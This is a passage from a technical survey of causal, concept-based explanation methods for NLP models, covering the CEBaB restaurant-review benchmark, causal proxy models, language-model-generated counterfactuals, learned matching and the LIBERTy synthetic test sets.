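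Other workers then labelled the texts. Five people judged whether a text was positive or negative about an aspect, or chose "can't tell", and five people rated the text overall from one to five stars. The majority label is the one that at least three of the five chose. In 642 cases a worker ended up judging a text they had written, but removing those votes changed only 24 majorities.

The tests use edit pairs, which are two texts from the same original whose labels differ for only one aspect. A pair can consist of an original and its edit, or of two edits. In the toy example, the version with terrible lobster forms a pair with the original, and also with the version that leaves out the lobster. The starting text in a test may therefore be an edit rather than a diner's original review.

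The whole dataset contains 9,768 edit pairs, spread unevenly over the concepts. Food accounts for 3,505 of them and noise for 1,613, so a plain average over pairs gives food more than twice the weight of noise. The concepts also differ in their mix of changes, with about 71% of the noise pairs going between good and bad, compared with 26% of the food pairs.

Many workers replaced or removed most of a review instead of just swapping an adjective. Abraham and colleagues measured each edit by dividing the number of characters changed by the length of the longer text. The distribution peaks around 0.28 and again around 0.77.

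### What the models may learn from

CEBaB keeps each review and all its edits in the same split of the data, so that researchers don't test a model on a close variant of a text from its training set. If readers reached no majority on even one text in a group, the whole group goes into the training set. This gives the test texts clear labels, but it probably also makes them easier to interpret than reviews in general.

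The training set comes in two versions. The inclusive version contains all 11,728 texts outside the development and test sets. The exclusive version contains 1,755 texts, one from each group of related texts, and Abraham and colleagues used it for their main experiments.

Abraham and colleagues withheld the other texts because they wanted to explain the usual kind of model, which learns from ordinary reviews and may confuse concepts that tend to occur together. Suppose a model instead trained on both the lobster review with a rude waiter, labelled four stars, and the version with a friendly waiter, labelled five. Thousands of such pairs would show the model directly what each concept contributes to the rating, but training data rarely includes them in practice.

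The restriction lowered performance only slightly. On the five-star task, BERT's F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and is averaged here over the classes, was 0.70 when trained on the exclusive set and 0.73 when trained on almost seven times as many texts.

The same worker's texts can appear in both the training and test sets, so a model could in principle learn a worker's habits in training and recognise them in the test set. To check this, Abraham and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to tell which of the ten most prolific workers had written a text. It was right 14% of the time, compared with 10% for random guesses, so the texts reveal little about who wrote them.

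### How good the edits are

Of all the texts, 88% received a majority star rating. The majority label matched the goal for 99% of the edits, so workers nearly always changed the aspect they were supposed to change, but this figure doesn't measure whether they left everything else alone. Labels for the other aspects reveal some unintended changes, but these labels are incomplete (14,065 texts have labels for food and only 9,541 for noise) and don't cover anything outside the four aspects.

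In one pair from a random sample that Abraham and colleagues printed, the edit changed more than the ambiance. The two texts are "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" Three of five readers found the first negative about the ambiance, and three of five found no opinion of it in the second, so the pair counts as a change from bad ambiance to no mention of ambiance. But the worker reversed the verdict on the whole visit, and the rating rose from one star to five. Removing a complaint about ambiance adds 0.91 stars on average, so a method that correctly predicted a modest effect would get a large error on this pair.

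Better evidence on noise comes from 176 pairs of different edits made to the same review with the same goal. In 132 of these pairs, both edits have a majority star rating, and in most of those the two ratings differ by at most one star. Abraham and colleagues conclude that editing adds some noise but has no major impact on the final rating.

That is reassuring for averages over hundreds of pairs, where the deviations partly cancel out, but less so for individual effects, because a one-star difference is as large as the average effect of going from bad to good service. If one edit raises a review's rating by one star and another raises it by two, the measured effect depends on which edit is in the dataset. The ICaCE-Error compares effects pair by pair before averaging, so even a perfect explanation would score above zero.

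The double edits do not show exactly how large this noise is. Some of the disagreement comes from the readers, since different people may have rated the two edits. Rounding also exaggerates the disagreement. When Abraham and colleagues compared average ratings instead of majority ratings, most double edits differed only slightly. More importantly, the ratings come from people, while the reference effects come from the model being explained, so BERT could give different outputs for two wordings that readers rate alike. Running BERT on both edits and comparing its outputs would measure the noise in the reference effects directly.

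### Effects on readers and effects on BERT

Researchers can also use the labels to estimate how each concept affects human ratings. The table compares these effects with the concepts' effects on a BERT model trained on the five-star task. To express the effects on BERT in stars, Abraham and colleagues took the model's most probable rating for each text, then averaged the differences between paired texts over pairs and over five training runs.

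| Concept | Bad to good: labels | Bad to good: BERT | Bad to no mention: labels | Bad to no mention: BERT | Good to no mention: labels | Good to no mention: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 | 1.37 | 1.00 | −1.02 | −0.82 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 | 0.91 | 0.89 | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.91 | 0.79 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.44 | −0.47 | −0.23 |

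Abraham and colleagues read this as a sign that BERT has captured the real-world effects. For changes from bad to good, ranking the concepts by effect size gives the same order for BERT as for the human readers' labels, with food well ahead. But BERT's effects are larger than those in the labels, by 45% for service and 37% for ambiance. An explanation of BERT that put the effect of better service at 0.98 stars, the figure from the labels, would therefore be wrong.

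Part of the gap for service may be due to the choice of reviews. In the labels, going from bad service to no mention adds 0.91 stars, and going from no mention to good service adds another 0.53, for a total of 1.44. If all three averages came from the same reviews, going straight from bad to good would also add 1.44 stars. It adds only 0.98, so the averages must come from different mixes of reviews. BERT's two steps add up to 1.34, close to its direct effect of 1.42. So it is unclear how much BERT exaggerates the importance of service.

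### The comparison of explanation methods

Abraham and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM (an older type of network that reads a text word by word) to predict ratings in two, three or five classes. They then scored seven explanation methods and a random explainer on these models by cosine distance, L2 distance and norm difference, repeating every experiment with five random seeds. These are the results for BERT with five classes, where lower is better.

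| Method | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| CONEXP | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Random explainer | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

Approx, the matching baseline, has the best norm difference and effectively ties with INLP on cosine distance, where the 0.02 gap is within the variation between seeds. S-Learner has the best L2 distance by a clear margin. Abraham and colleagues conclude that Approx performed best overall, and that INLP and S-Learner were the only other methods to score best on any measure.

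The L2 scores are less impressive when compared with a method that always predicts no change. TCAV's estimates were probably close to zero here, as they were for GPT-2 with three classes, so its scores suggest that such a method would have an L2 error of about 0.8. Only S-Learner's error is clearly lower than that.

Approx and S-Learner probably differ because Approx relies on a single matched review. BERT's output for that review may be far from its output for the true counterfactual, so Approx's estimates have realistic sizes but vary a lot with the choice of match. S-Learner's regression smooths out this variation and gives smaller, steadier estimates. This would explain why Approx does better on norm difference and S-Learner on L2. Consistent with this explanation, when Gat and colleagues later averaged over ten matches instead of using one, Approx's L2 error for BERT fell from 0.81 to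 0.68, while its norm difference barely changed, from 0.45 to 0.43.

The full results cover 36 comparisons (four models, three versions of the task and three distances). Counting ties at two decimal places, Approx has the lowest error in 19 and S-Learner in 13. Approx does especially well with two classes, where its L2 error is 0.18 to 0.20 and S-Learner's is 0.31 or 0.32. The claim that only INLP and S-Learner matched the baseline does not hold beyond BERT with five classes. With two classes, for example, CONEXP has the best cosine distance for all four models.

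CONEXP's success with two classes shows why a single distance can mislead. CONEXP often gets the direction of a change right but greatly overstates its size. For BERT, its L2 error is 0.51, compared with 0.31 for TCAV, whose estimates were again probably close to zero. CONEXP's error is larger because it predicts the same change for every review, while most changes to a single concept do not turn a negative review into a positive one. In the human labels, going from bad to good food raises the share of positive ratings by 0.77, but the same change in noise levels raises it by only 0.08.

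INLP has a good cosine distance for some models but not for GPT-2. With five classes, it scores 0.59 for BERT and 0.58 for RoBERTa, but for GPT-2 it scores 1.00 with any number of classes, which is no better than guessing. Abraham and colleagues suggest that INLP and Approx may do well because both stay close to the original model, while CausaLM trains a new one. The GPT-2 results count against this explanation, and so does S-Learner, which does about as well as Approx without running the explained model on the review.

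### How much the baseline was told

Abraham and colleagues call their results "starkly negative" for existing explanation methods, because a simple baseline, Approx, beat most of them. D'Oosterlinck later said Approx gave the most accurate interpretations of all. But Approx used more information than most of the methods it was compared with.

For BERT with five classes, methods that receive more information generally have smaller cosine distances. Approx and S-Learner, which receive both the direction and the labels, score 0.61 and 0.63. CONEXP receives only the direction and scores 0.72. The methods that receive neither score between 0.78 and 1.11, except for INLP. Unequal information could produce this ordering even if all the methods were equally good at using the information they received.

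Gat and colleagues' random-match baseline matches only on the new value of the concept. For BERT, it had a cosine error of 0.62 and an L2 error of 0.96. Approx, which also matches the other labels, had errors of 0.58 and 0.81. Matching the other labels thus improved the accuracy of the estimates' size more than that of their direction.

The fairest comparison in the 2022 results is therefore between Approx and S-Learner, which have the same information, and neither is clearly better. TCAV and ConceptSHAP, as Abraham and colleagues adapted them, had cosine distances of at least 0.99 for every model and version of the task, so neither gave useful predictions of how changing a concept would shift the output. The results cannot show how CausaLM or INLP would compare with Approx if they could use the same labels and direction.

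### The dataset since 2022

These scores are for small models from 2019 or earlier, most of them trained on fewer than two thousand short reviews, and should not be taken as estimates for current systems. Gat and colleagues later used the dataset to explain Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which they prompted for ratings rather than trained on reviews. With a single match, Approx had cosine errors of 0.49 and 0.54, only slightly lower than for BERT. Simple matching is therefore a weak explanation method for larger models too, though Gat and colleagues did not rerun the other methods from 2022.

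*MCCE* (2024) proposes an explanation method for cases where some concepts are unlabelled, and uses the test set to explain BERT, RoBERTa and Llama-3. It describes CEBaB as the only known dataset with human-verified approximate counterfactual texts. Other researchers use the reviews and their labels for prediction tasks without measuring causal effects, and high accuracy on these tasks is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) reduces the task to predicting whether a review has more than three stars. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) treats the overall rating as a fifth concept and has models predict which label is most common among the five.

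Toker and colleagues object that the reviews are short and simple, that there are only four concepts with no hierarchy among them, and that the human edits only approximate the true counterfactuals. The first two limitations restrict how far the results generalise. The third also affects the scores, as the Shorebreak pair shows.

Even with these noisy references, methods could score much better than they did in 2022. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* trained explainers on the edited reviews that Abraham and colleagues had withheld. For BERT with five classes, the best of these explainers had cosine, L2 and norm errors of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.24, compared with the best 2022 scores of 0.59, 0.74 and 0.44. Adding the same edits to S-Learner's training data reduced its L2 error only from 0.74 to 0.73.

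## Explanation methods built from approximate counterfactuals

The explanation methods that Abraham and colleagues compared learn from ordinary reviews alone. Their designers mostly assumed that counterfactual texts would be unavailable. Later methods use approximate counterfactuals, either to train a network that predicts the effect of a change or to replace the missing text when producing an explanation. These methods have much lower errors on CEBaB, although some learned from the same crowdworkers' edits that provide the reference effects.

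### Training a copy of the explained model

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* introduces an explainer that starts as an exact copy of the explained model. Write *f* for the explained model, whose weights stay fixed, and *P* for the copy, called the proxy. The training data are pairs of texts, a review *x* and an approximate counterfactual *x̃* in which the concept *C* has the new value *c*′. One part of the training loss keeps the proxy's ordinary behaviour in line with the explained model:

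*L*<sub>mimic</sub> = CE(*f*(*x*), *P*(*x*)).

CE stands for cross-entropy, which is lowest when the proxy's class probabilities equal those of the explained model. The target is the model's output rather than the readers' star rating, so the proxy also has to learn the model's mistakes.

Another part of the loss teaches the proxy about changes. In the input-token variant, the researchers create a new token *t* for each change, such as "service becomes good", and append it to the review:

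*L*<sub>input</sub> = CE(*f*(*x̃*), *P*(*x*; *t*)).

The proxy reads the original lobster review followed by the token, and is trained to output what the explained model outputs for the version with a friendly waiter. The token gets its meaning only from training. The total loss is *L*<sub>mimic</sub> + 3*L*<sub>input</sub>, so errors in predicting the output for a changed review count three times as much as errors for the original.

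After training, the proxy no longer needs a counterfactual text. The estimated effect is

*P*(*x*; *t*) − *f*(*x*).

If the proxy outputs (0.12, 0.23, 0.65) for the lobster review with the token, the estimate is (−0.08, −0.27, 0.35), and the true effect is (−0.1, −0.3, 0.4).

The researchers trained proxies on two sets of pairs. The first set contains 19,684 human-written pairs, which came from edits that Abraham and colleagues had withheld from their main experiments. The second contains 74,574 sampled pairs, each matching an ordinary training review with another review whose labels differ in only one concept. Approx uses the same kind of match, but here the pairs serve as training data.

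### Swapping internal states

The hidden-state variant tells the proxy about the change without a token. It reserves a slot in the proxy's activations for each concept. To explain the effect of good service on the lobster review, one picks any training review with good service as a source, runs the proxy on it and saves the contents of the service slot. One then runs the proxy on the lobster review, overwrites its service slot with the saved numbers, and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. This operation is an interchange intervention. If *H*<sub>C</sub> is the slot and *s* the source review, the training loss is

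*L*<sub>hidden</sub> = CE(*f*(*x̃*), *P*<sub>H<sub>C</sub> ← H<sub>C</sub>(s)</sub>(*x*)).

The proxy receives information about the changed service only through the swapped numbers, so reducing the loss requires that slot to hold whatever matters about service. The source may also differ from the lobster review in food or noise, so information about food in the service slot would cause errors, and training tends to remove it. For BERT, each slot is 192 numbers in the tenth of twelve layers. Another loss term trains a small classifier to predict each concept's label from its slot.

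Training on swaps accounts for nearly all of this variant's success. With human-written pairs and BERT as the explained model, the L2 error was 0.45 for the full method, 0.47 without the label classifier and 0.79 without the swap loss. Swapping the same slots in an untrained copy of BERT gave 0.80. BERT evidently doesn't store the concept of service in that slot without swap training. The slot's location is therefore no evidence of where the explained model stores the concept, even if the proxy predicts the model's outputs well.

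The researchers suggest deploying the proxy in place of the explained model. On the five-star task, the hidden-state proxy had an F1 score of 0.69, compared with 0.70 for BERT, and it predicted its own responses to edits with an L2 error of 0.38. Its slots also make word attributions more specific. For a review with loud music, tasteless decorations, friendly waiters and delicious pasta, attributions computed through the noise slot picked out "loud", and those through the service slot picked out "friendly" and "waiter". However, the slots separate the concepts only partly. Attributions through the service slot also picked out "delicious". When the researchers filled the food slot from reviews that don't mention food, the correlation between food labels and predicted ratings fell by 57.5%, but the correlations for other concepts changed too.

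### How much the proxies improved on earlier methods

The table gives errors for BERT with five classes. It includes GPT-3, an early large language model, which rewrote each review after seeing a few example pairs. The first row combines the best score any 2022 method achieved on each distance.

| Method | Pairs used | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier scores | None | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
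| Proxy with random weights | None | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Proxy, input token | Sampled | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Proxy, hidden state | Sampled | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3 rewrites | Sampled | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Proxy, input token | Human-written | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Proxy, hidden state | Human-written | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3 rewrites | Human-written | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The second row shows that cosine distance can be misleading. A network with random weights contains no information about restaurants or BERT, yet its cosine distance of 0.52 beats every method from 2022, presumably because its estimate and the reference effect both subtract BERT's actual output. Compared with this baseline, 0.45 is a modest improvement and 0.35 a substantial one. The L2 errors don't have this problem, since the random network scores 0.81.

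A proxy trained on the sampled pairs has an L2 error of 0.63, compared with 0.81 for Approx, which uses the same kind of match. The proxy probably does better because it averages over matches. There are about 42 sampled pairs for each of the 1,755 training texts, so its training data include several matches for the same change to the same review. The explained model gives a different output for each match, and the proxy minimises its loss by predicting their average. An average is less sensitive to one odd match, which is also why Approx does better with ten matches than with one.

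The two variants perform about equally. The researchers chose the hidden-state variant's layer and slot size using test-set scores, which may slightly inflate its results.

### Rewriting the text with a language model

A language model can also write the counterfactual at the moment someone wants an explanation. One runs the explained model on the rewrite and subtracts its output on the original. This is the formula for the empirical ICaCE, with a language model in place of the crowdworker. The output on the original appears in both the estimate and the reference effect, so it cancels from the L2 error:

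L2 = ‖*f*(*x̃*<sub>machine</sub>) − *f*(*x̃*<sub>human</sub>)‖.

The score therefore measures whether the explained model responds similarly to two rewrites of the same review. The machine-written rewrite can get a perfect score even if its wording is quite different from the other's.

The examples in the prompt strongly affect GPT-3's counterfactuals. For the human-written condition in the table, GPT-3 saw six reviews with their human edits, all starting from the same value of the concept and the same overall sentiment. Given a review with an unresponsive server, good food and a romantic setting, it made the server attentive and left the rest unchanged. For the sampled condition, the examples were four pairs of reviews by different diners, and GPT-3 likewise wrote a different review instead of editing the one it was given. A diner's complaint about average food at a famous chef's restaurant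 became "The service was amazing and the food was alright." The L2 error was 0.71 with the sampled pairs and 0.45 with the human edits.

Gat and colleagues tested three generators on CEBaB. The first was the 2023 version of ChatGPT with instructions only. The second was ChatGPT with three human edits per concept as examples, twelve in total. The third was T5, a much smaller language model, which they trained on the human edits in CEBaB's larger training set. Averaged over five explained models and the three distances, the errors were 0.32, 0.30 and 0.28, respectively. ChatGPT, the stronger language model, was almost as accurate with twelve edits as T5 was after training on more than 9,000.

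Restaurant reviews are an easy case because the four concepts supposedly don't affect one another. Gat and colleagues also tried a patient's message describing a cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste. In their causal graph, the same disease can cause the cough and the loss of taste, and a bad cough can cause a sore throat. To estimate the direct effect of the cough, they prompted GPT-4 to make the cough weaker and keep the other two symptoms fixed, which it did. For the total effect, they prompted it to keep only the loss of taste fixed and mentioned that a cough could affect the throat. One rewrite left the throat almost as painful as before, and another reduced the pain to a slight soreness.

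Both rewrites are reasonable, because a milder cough doesn't always relieve the throat. But the total effect can be right only if the throat improves in GPT-4's rewrites as often as it does in real patients with a milder cough. Gat and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold, and suggest weighting the rewrites by the true probabilities. That requires knowing those probabilities, which a causal graph alone doesn't supply.

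### Learning which review to match

Calling a language model for every explanation takes time and money, and may require sending private text to another company. Gat and colleagues therefore also developed a matching method that uses a language model only during training. An encoder turns each review into a vector. To explain the effect of good service on the lobster review, the method finds the review with good service whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the lobster review's.

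An ordinary encoder measures similarity by topic and wording, but the estimate requires matches that agree on the confounders and, ideally, on length and style. Gat and colleagues train a separate encoder for each concept, using four sets of texts for each training review. The table shows their examples for the lobster review.

| Set | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | ChatGPT changes the service | "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." |
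| Valid matches | Reviews with the same confounder labels | "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." |
| Misspecified counterfactuals | ChatGPT changes another concept | "Excellent lobster and rude waiter." |
| Misspecified matches | Reviews with different confounder labels | "Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food." |

The encoder should rank these sets in the order shown. To teach it the order, Gat and colleagues use a contrastive loss, which pulls a review towards one set of texts, *X*<sub>+</sub>, and away from another, *X*<sub>−</sub>:

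*L*(*x*, *X*<sub>+</sub>, *X*<sub>−</sub>) = −log [ Σ<sub>+</sub> e<sup>s/τ</sup> / (Σ<sub>+</sub> e<sup>s/τ</sup> + Σ<sub>−</sub> e<sup>s/τ</sup>) ].

*s* is the similarity between *x* and a text in the set, and τ is a constant, 0.1 in their experiments. Suppose the lobster review has a similarity of 0.8 to the counterfactual and 0.7 to the misspecified one. The fraction is then 0.73 and the loss 0.31. If training moves the similarities to 0.9 and 0.5, the loss drops to 0.02. Four sets form six pairs, and the full loss has six terms, which together are meant to enforce the ranking.

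With a single match, the trained encoder had an average error of 0.52 on CEBaB, compared with 0.58 for Approx, 0.59 for each of two ordinary encoders, and 0.66 for a random review with the wanted concept value. Generation did far better than all of these, but Toker and colleagues later found the opposite order on their LIBERTy datasets.

Two other matching methods did no better than random. An encoder trained to predict star ratings scored 0.66, probably because it finds reviews with the same rating as the original, whereas the counterfactual would often have a different one. Propensity matching, a standard technique in medical statistics, scored 0.70. It pairs units with a similar probability of receiving the treatment. But the text of a review shows whether the service was good, so a classifier's probability is close to 0 for one group and close to 1 for the other. The nearest match may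 just be the review whose praise of the service is hardest to detect.

Apparently, very little of the encoder's advantage comes from the complexity of its loss. Averaged over the explained models, the L2 error was 0.65 with all four sets and between 0.66 and 0.67 when Gat and colleagues left out any one of them. When they left out everything that ChatGPT had written, the error was 0.66. Without any of this training, the same kind of encoder had an error of about 0.76. Some training on the right task clearly helps, but valid and invalid matches among ordinary reviews seem to be enough. Labels predicted by ChatGPT worked as well as human labels.

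The loss does matter when the candidates include near-copies of the original. After Gat and colleagues added misspecified counterfactuals to the candidates, the L2 error rose to 0.70 for the full method and to 0.83 for an encoder that had not trained on such texts. This could matter when a candidate set is filled with machine-written variants, but a collection of reviews by different diners won't contain many near-copies.

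Gat and colleagues also added the true test counterfactuals, which are the crowdworkers' edits, to the candidates. The average error fell to 0.09, well below that of any generator. They take this as a sign that matching could be the best method with a good enough candidate set, though they call that condition impractical. But the reference effect is computed from these same edits, so the error is zero whenever the encoder retrieves the right one. The L2 error was 0.13 instead of the usual 0.65, so the encoder retrieved the right edit about four times in five if its other choices were as inaccurate as usual. This is a good retrieval result, though the edits are easier to find because they share many words with the originals. The test doesn't show how well matching would work with good candidates that don't include the true counterfactual.

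### Averaging over several counterfactuals

A single counterfactual may contain an odd phrase that shifts the explained model's output. One remedy is to use *K* counterfactuals and average the estimated effects:

(1/*K*) Σ<sub>k</sub> [*f*(*x̃*<sub>k</sub>) − *f*(*x*)].

Averaging ten lowered the average error of every method that Gat and colleagues tested.

| Method | One counterfactual | Ten counterfactuals |
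|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Learned matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Approx | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Ordinary sentence encoder | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Random match | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Propensity matching | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Ten random reviews with the right concept value do better than one Approx match and almost as well as one learned match. Comparing matching methods therefore means little unless they use the same number of matches.

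To see what averaging can and can't fix, return to the model that adds 1 star for good service and 2 for good food, where 80% of reviews with good service also have good food. Take a review in which both are bad. Its counterfactual with good service should have 1 added star. A random review with good service has 3 added stars with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2, for an average of 2.6 and a variance of 0.64. The expected squared error is

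(2.6 − 1)² + 0.64/*K*,

which is 3.2 for one match, 2.62 for ten and never less than 2.56. The second term is bad luck in the choice of match, and averaging removes it. The first is confounding by food, which remains however many reviews one averages. A method that matches on food removes the first term, and averaging then takes care of differences in wording. The theorem on order-faithfulness by Gat and colleagues likewise assumes that errors cancel out on average.

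Averaging helps ChatGPT less than it helps the matching methods. When ChatGPT is given examples, averaging lowers its error only from 0.30 to 0.28. Most of the remaining error must come from either an error shared by all its rewrites or noise in the human edits used as the reference, and generating more rewrites would not reduce either one.

Using more matches reduces error only up to a point, because each additional match is less similar to the original. When Gat and colleagues explained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the L2 error of learned matching was lowest at about 20 matches. With 100 matches, the error was as high as with one. They used ten matches throughout, without tuning the number.

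### Time, money and access

Learned matching took 0.03 seconds to explain one review, compared with 0.84 for T5 and about 2.5 for ChatGPT. Approx was as slow as T5, at 0.86 seconds, because it first runs three classifiers to predict the confounders. For 100 reviews, learned matching took 0.27 seconds, compared with 84 for T5 and about 250 for ChatGPT. Gat and colleagues describe matching as up to 1,000 times faster, but that figure relies on matching processing the 100 reviews together, while the generators' times are the time for one review multiplied by 100. For a single review, learned matching is about 80 times faster than ChatGPT.

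In the proxy experiments, generating 4,000 rewrites with GPT-3 cost about $50 at 2022 prices, or just over one cent each, compared with 25 cents for a crowdworker's edit. The rewrites also don't depend on the explained model, so the same set can be used to explain any number of models, whereas a proxy has to be trained again for each one. As designed, the proxy also starts from the explained model's weights, which rules out models that are available only through a company's interface.

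D'Oosterlinck, who helped develop the proxies, argues that an explanation method should produce accurate estimates, however it arrives at them. This is his reply to critics who might object that a proxy explains one opaque network with another. He also sees a paradox in practical interpretability, because people have to validate an explanation before relying on it and could often spend the same effort testing the model's behaviour directly.

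With generated counterfactuals, explaining and testing are the same activity, since the explanation consists of running the model on a changed input. This overlap is a bigger problem for proxies, because validating a proxy requires reliable counterfactuals for the domain, and those already answer the question for the inputs they cover. The proxy is useful only if it remains accurate on the many inputs for which nobody has written a counterfactual.

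### Human edits in both training and testing

For BERT, training on human-written pairs instead of sampled ones lowers the proxies' L2 error from about 0.6 to 0.45. There are only about a quarter as many human-written pairs, so the improvement must come from their quality. Human edits are better for estimating a concept's effect because they describe the same restaurant visit and keep much of the wording, while a sampled match replaces the whole review.

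But crowdworkers wrote the test edits too, under the same instructions. A method can therefore also improve its score by learning how crowdworkers edit. For example, the worker who removed the complaint about ambiance at Shorebreak did so by changing "hated" to "loved". If many workers do this, a proxy trained on their edits will learn to predict a large jump in the rating, which will improve its score. A language model that removed only the complaint would score worse, even though its counterfactual would be better.

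Comparing the generators gives some idea of how much this matters. ChatGPT without examples had learned nothing from CEBaB's training edits, and its error was 0.32, compared with 0.28 for T5, so most of generation's lead over matching doesn't come from imitating the crowdworkers. Imitation may have reduced T5's error by more than this 0.04 gap, though, because T5 is a weaker model and might have done much worse than ChatGPT without those edits.

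The clearest evidence that the proxies improved is the fall in L2 error from 0.74 to between 0.60 and 0.63 with sampled pairs, although the researchers still used the cosine error on human edits in the development set to decide when to stop training. The further fall to 0.45 reflects both better training pairs and their closer resemblance to the test set. To separate these effects, one could train a proxy on machine-written pairs and score it on human edits, or have a different group of people write a new test set under different instructions. Testing on edits by new workers from the same group would help less, because the concern is the habits that workers share.

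CEBaB's double edits (two edits of the same review with the same goal) could also provide a human baseline. If BERT's outputs for the two edits differed by 0.45 on average, the proxies would already be as good as a second crowdworker, whereas a difference of 0.2 would mean they could still improve a lot.

### A stance test set written by GPT-4

Gat and colleagues had GPT-4 write a second test set to check their conclusions. They started from 4,000 tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism or Hillary Clinton, labelled by whether the writer supports, opposes or is neutral towards the subject. The concepts to explain are the writer's age (teenager or elderly), gender (female or male) and job (farmer or professor), each of which can also be unknown.

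They left 30% of the tweets unchanged. For each of the rest, they picked two of the three traits and had GPT-4 rewrite the tweet to sound like someone with those traits. They chose the traits to correlate with the tweet's original stance. Of the tweets in a farmer's voice, 66% came from tweets that opposed their subject and 8% from tweets that supported it. For professors, the figures were 25% and 52%. A model trained on these labels can therefore learn to treat sounding like a farmer as a sign of opposition. GPT-4 also wrote six counterfactuals for each of the 500 test tweets, changing one trait at a time.

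Gat and colleagues explained two models, one trained on the original stance labels and the other on labels that GPT-4 assigned to the rewritten tweets. GPT-4 labeled 65% of the tweets neutral, compared with 26% in the original labels, which weakened the correlations and therefore the effects of the traits. The table gives errors with one counterfactual.

| Method | Original labels: L2 | Original labels: cosine | New labels: L2 | New labels: cosine |
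|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Learned matching | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary sentence encoder | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Random match | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.85 |

The ranking is the same as on CEBaB, and Gat and colleagues consider their conclusions confirmed. However, learned matching is barely better than an ordinary encoder for the model with new labels, and no method predicts the direction of the effects well. Small true effects would explain the low L2 error and high cosine distance for that model.

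The design also favours generation over matching. To test matching on unfamiliar material, Gat and colleagues allowed only candidates about other subjects, so a tweet about feminism might be matched with one about climate change. Subject is one of the concepts that a match should hold fixed, and a rewrite can easily do so. The reference texts are also machine-written, as Gat and colleagues note. ChatGPT and GPT-4 come from the same company and received almost identical instructions, so their agreement may partly reflect similar ways of imitating how farmers talk.

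In one example, GPT-4 edited a tweet in a teenage girl's voice about being shouted at by a stranger, changing the writer's job to farmer. It replaced the opening "OMG" with "Gosh" and "stepmom" with "ma", and moved the incident to the fields. The new writer may sound older as well as more rural, in which case the edit changed two concepts. Even if it changed only one, the reference effect measures how the explained model responds to GPT-4's impression of a farmer, and tweets by actual farmers might have a different effect.

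## Test sets generated from a known causal model

The counterfactual texts in CEBaB are crowdworkers' guesses at how a diner would have described better service, and those for the stance tweets are GPT-4's guesses at how a farmer would tweet. Toker and colleagues avoided such guesses in LIBERTy by specifying the whole process that produces the texts. Equations determine the concepts, and a language model with fixed settings turns them into text. Changing one concept and rerunning the process gives the counterfactual by definition.

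### From equations to personal statements

LIBERTy consists of three datasets, each with its own causal graph. In the CV-screening dataset, the explained model reads a job applicant's personal statement and classifies the applicant as "not recommended", "potential hire" or "recommended". Race, gender and age have no causes in the graph, so a program draws them at random. Every other concept depends on earlier concepts and on a random noise term, which stands for everything the graph leaves out. Education, for example, has four levels, from 0 for high school to 3 for a doctorate:

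education = round(0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise), limited to the range 0 to 3.

Gender is 0 for women and 1 for men, the three age groups are numbered 0 to 2, and race is numbered 0 to 3 (Black, Hispanic, White, Asian). Toker and colleagues took some inspiration from US labour statistics but don't present the equations as a description of society. They argue that a test of explanations needs only a fully known process, because a faithful explanation describes the model rather than the world.

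GPT-4o then writes the statement. It receives the concept values, a persona and a template, but not the causal graph. The persona supplies a motivation, a skill and a family anecdote that suit a particular job, and the template outlines the structure of a real personal statement. Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, prepared both. GPT-4o runs at temperature zero, so it always picks the most probable next word. Without the persona and template, it would write the same generic text every time it received the same concept values.

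### One applicant with a different gender

Computing a structural counterfactual means keeping the background factors of the original case, changing the concept, and then recomputing everything downstream of it. Here the background factors are the noise terms, the persona and the template. In most applications they would have to be inferred, but the LIBERTy program recorded them.

The table shows what happens to a Hispanic woman in the middle age group when her gender changes and all the noise stays the same. The noise values are illustrative. Each entry in the last two columns gives the sum before rounding, followed by the resulting value.

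| Concept | Equation before rounding | Noise | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.4 × (race + age + gender) | 0.4 | 1.2: bachelor's | 1.6: master's |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.45 × education + 0.25 × age | 0.2 | 0.9: medium | 1.35: medium |
| Work experience | 0.5 × age + 0.3 × education | 0.5 | 1.3: 6–10 years | 1.6: 11–25 years |
| Volunteering | 0.2 × education + 0.3 × status | −0.3 | 0.2: no | 0.4: no |
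| Certificates | 0.15 × (education + experience) | 0.1 | 0.4: no | 0.7: yes |
| Quality | 0.3 × (education + volunteering + certificates + experience) | 0.1 | 0.7: potential hire | 1.6: recommended |
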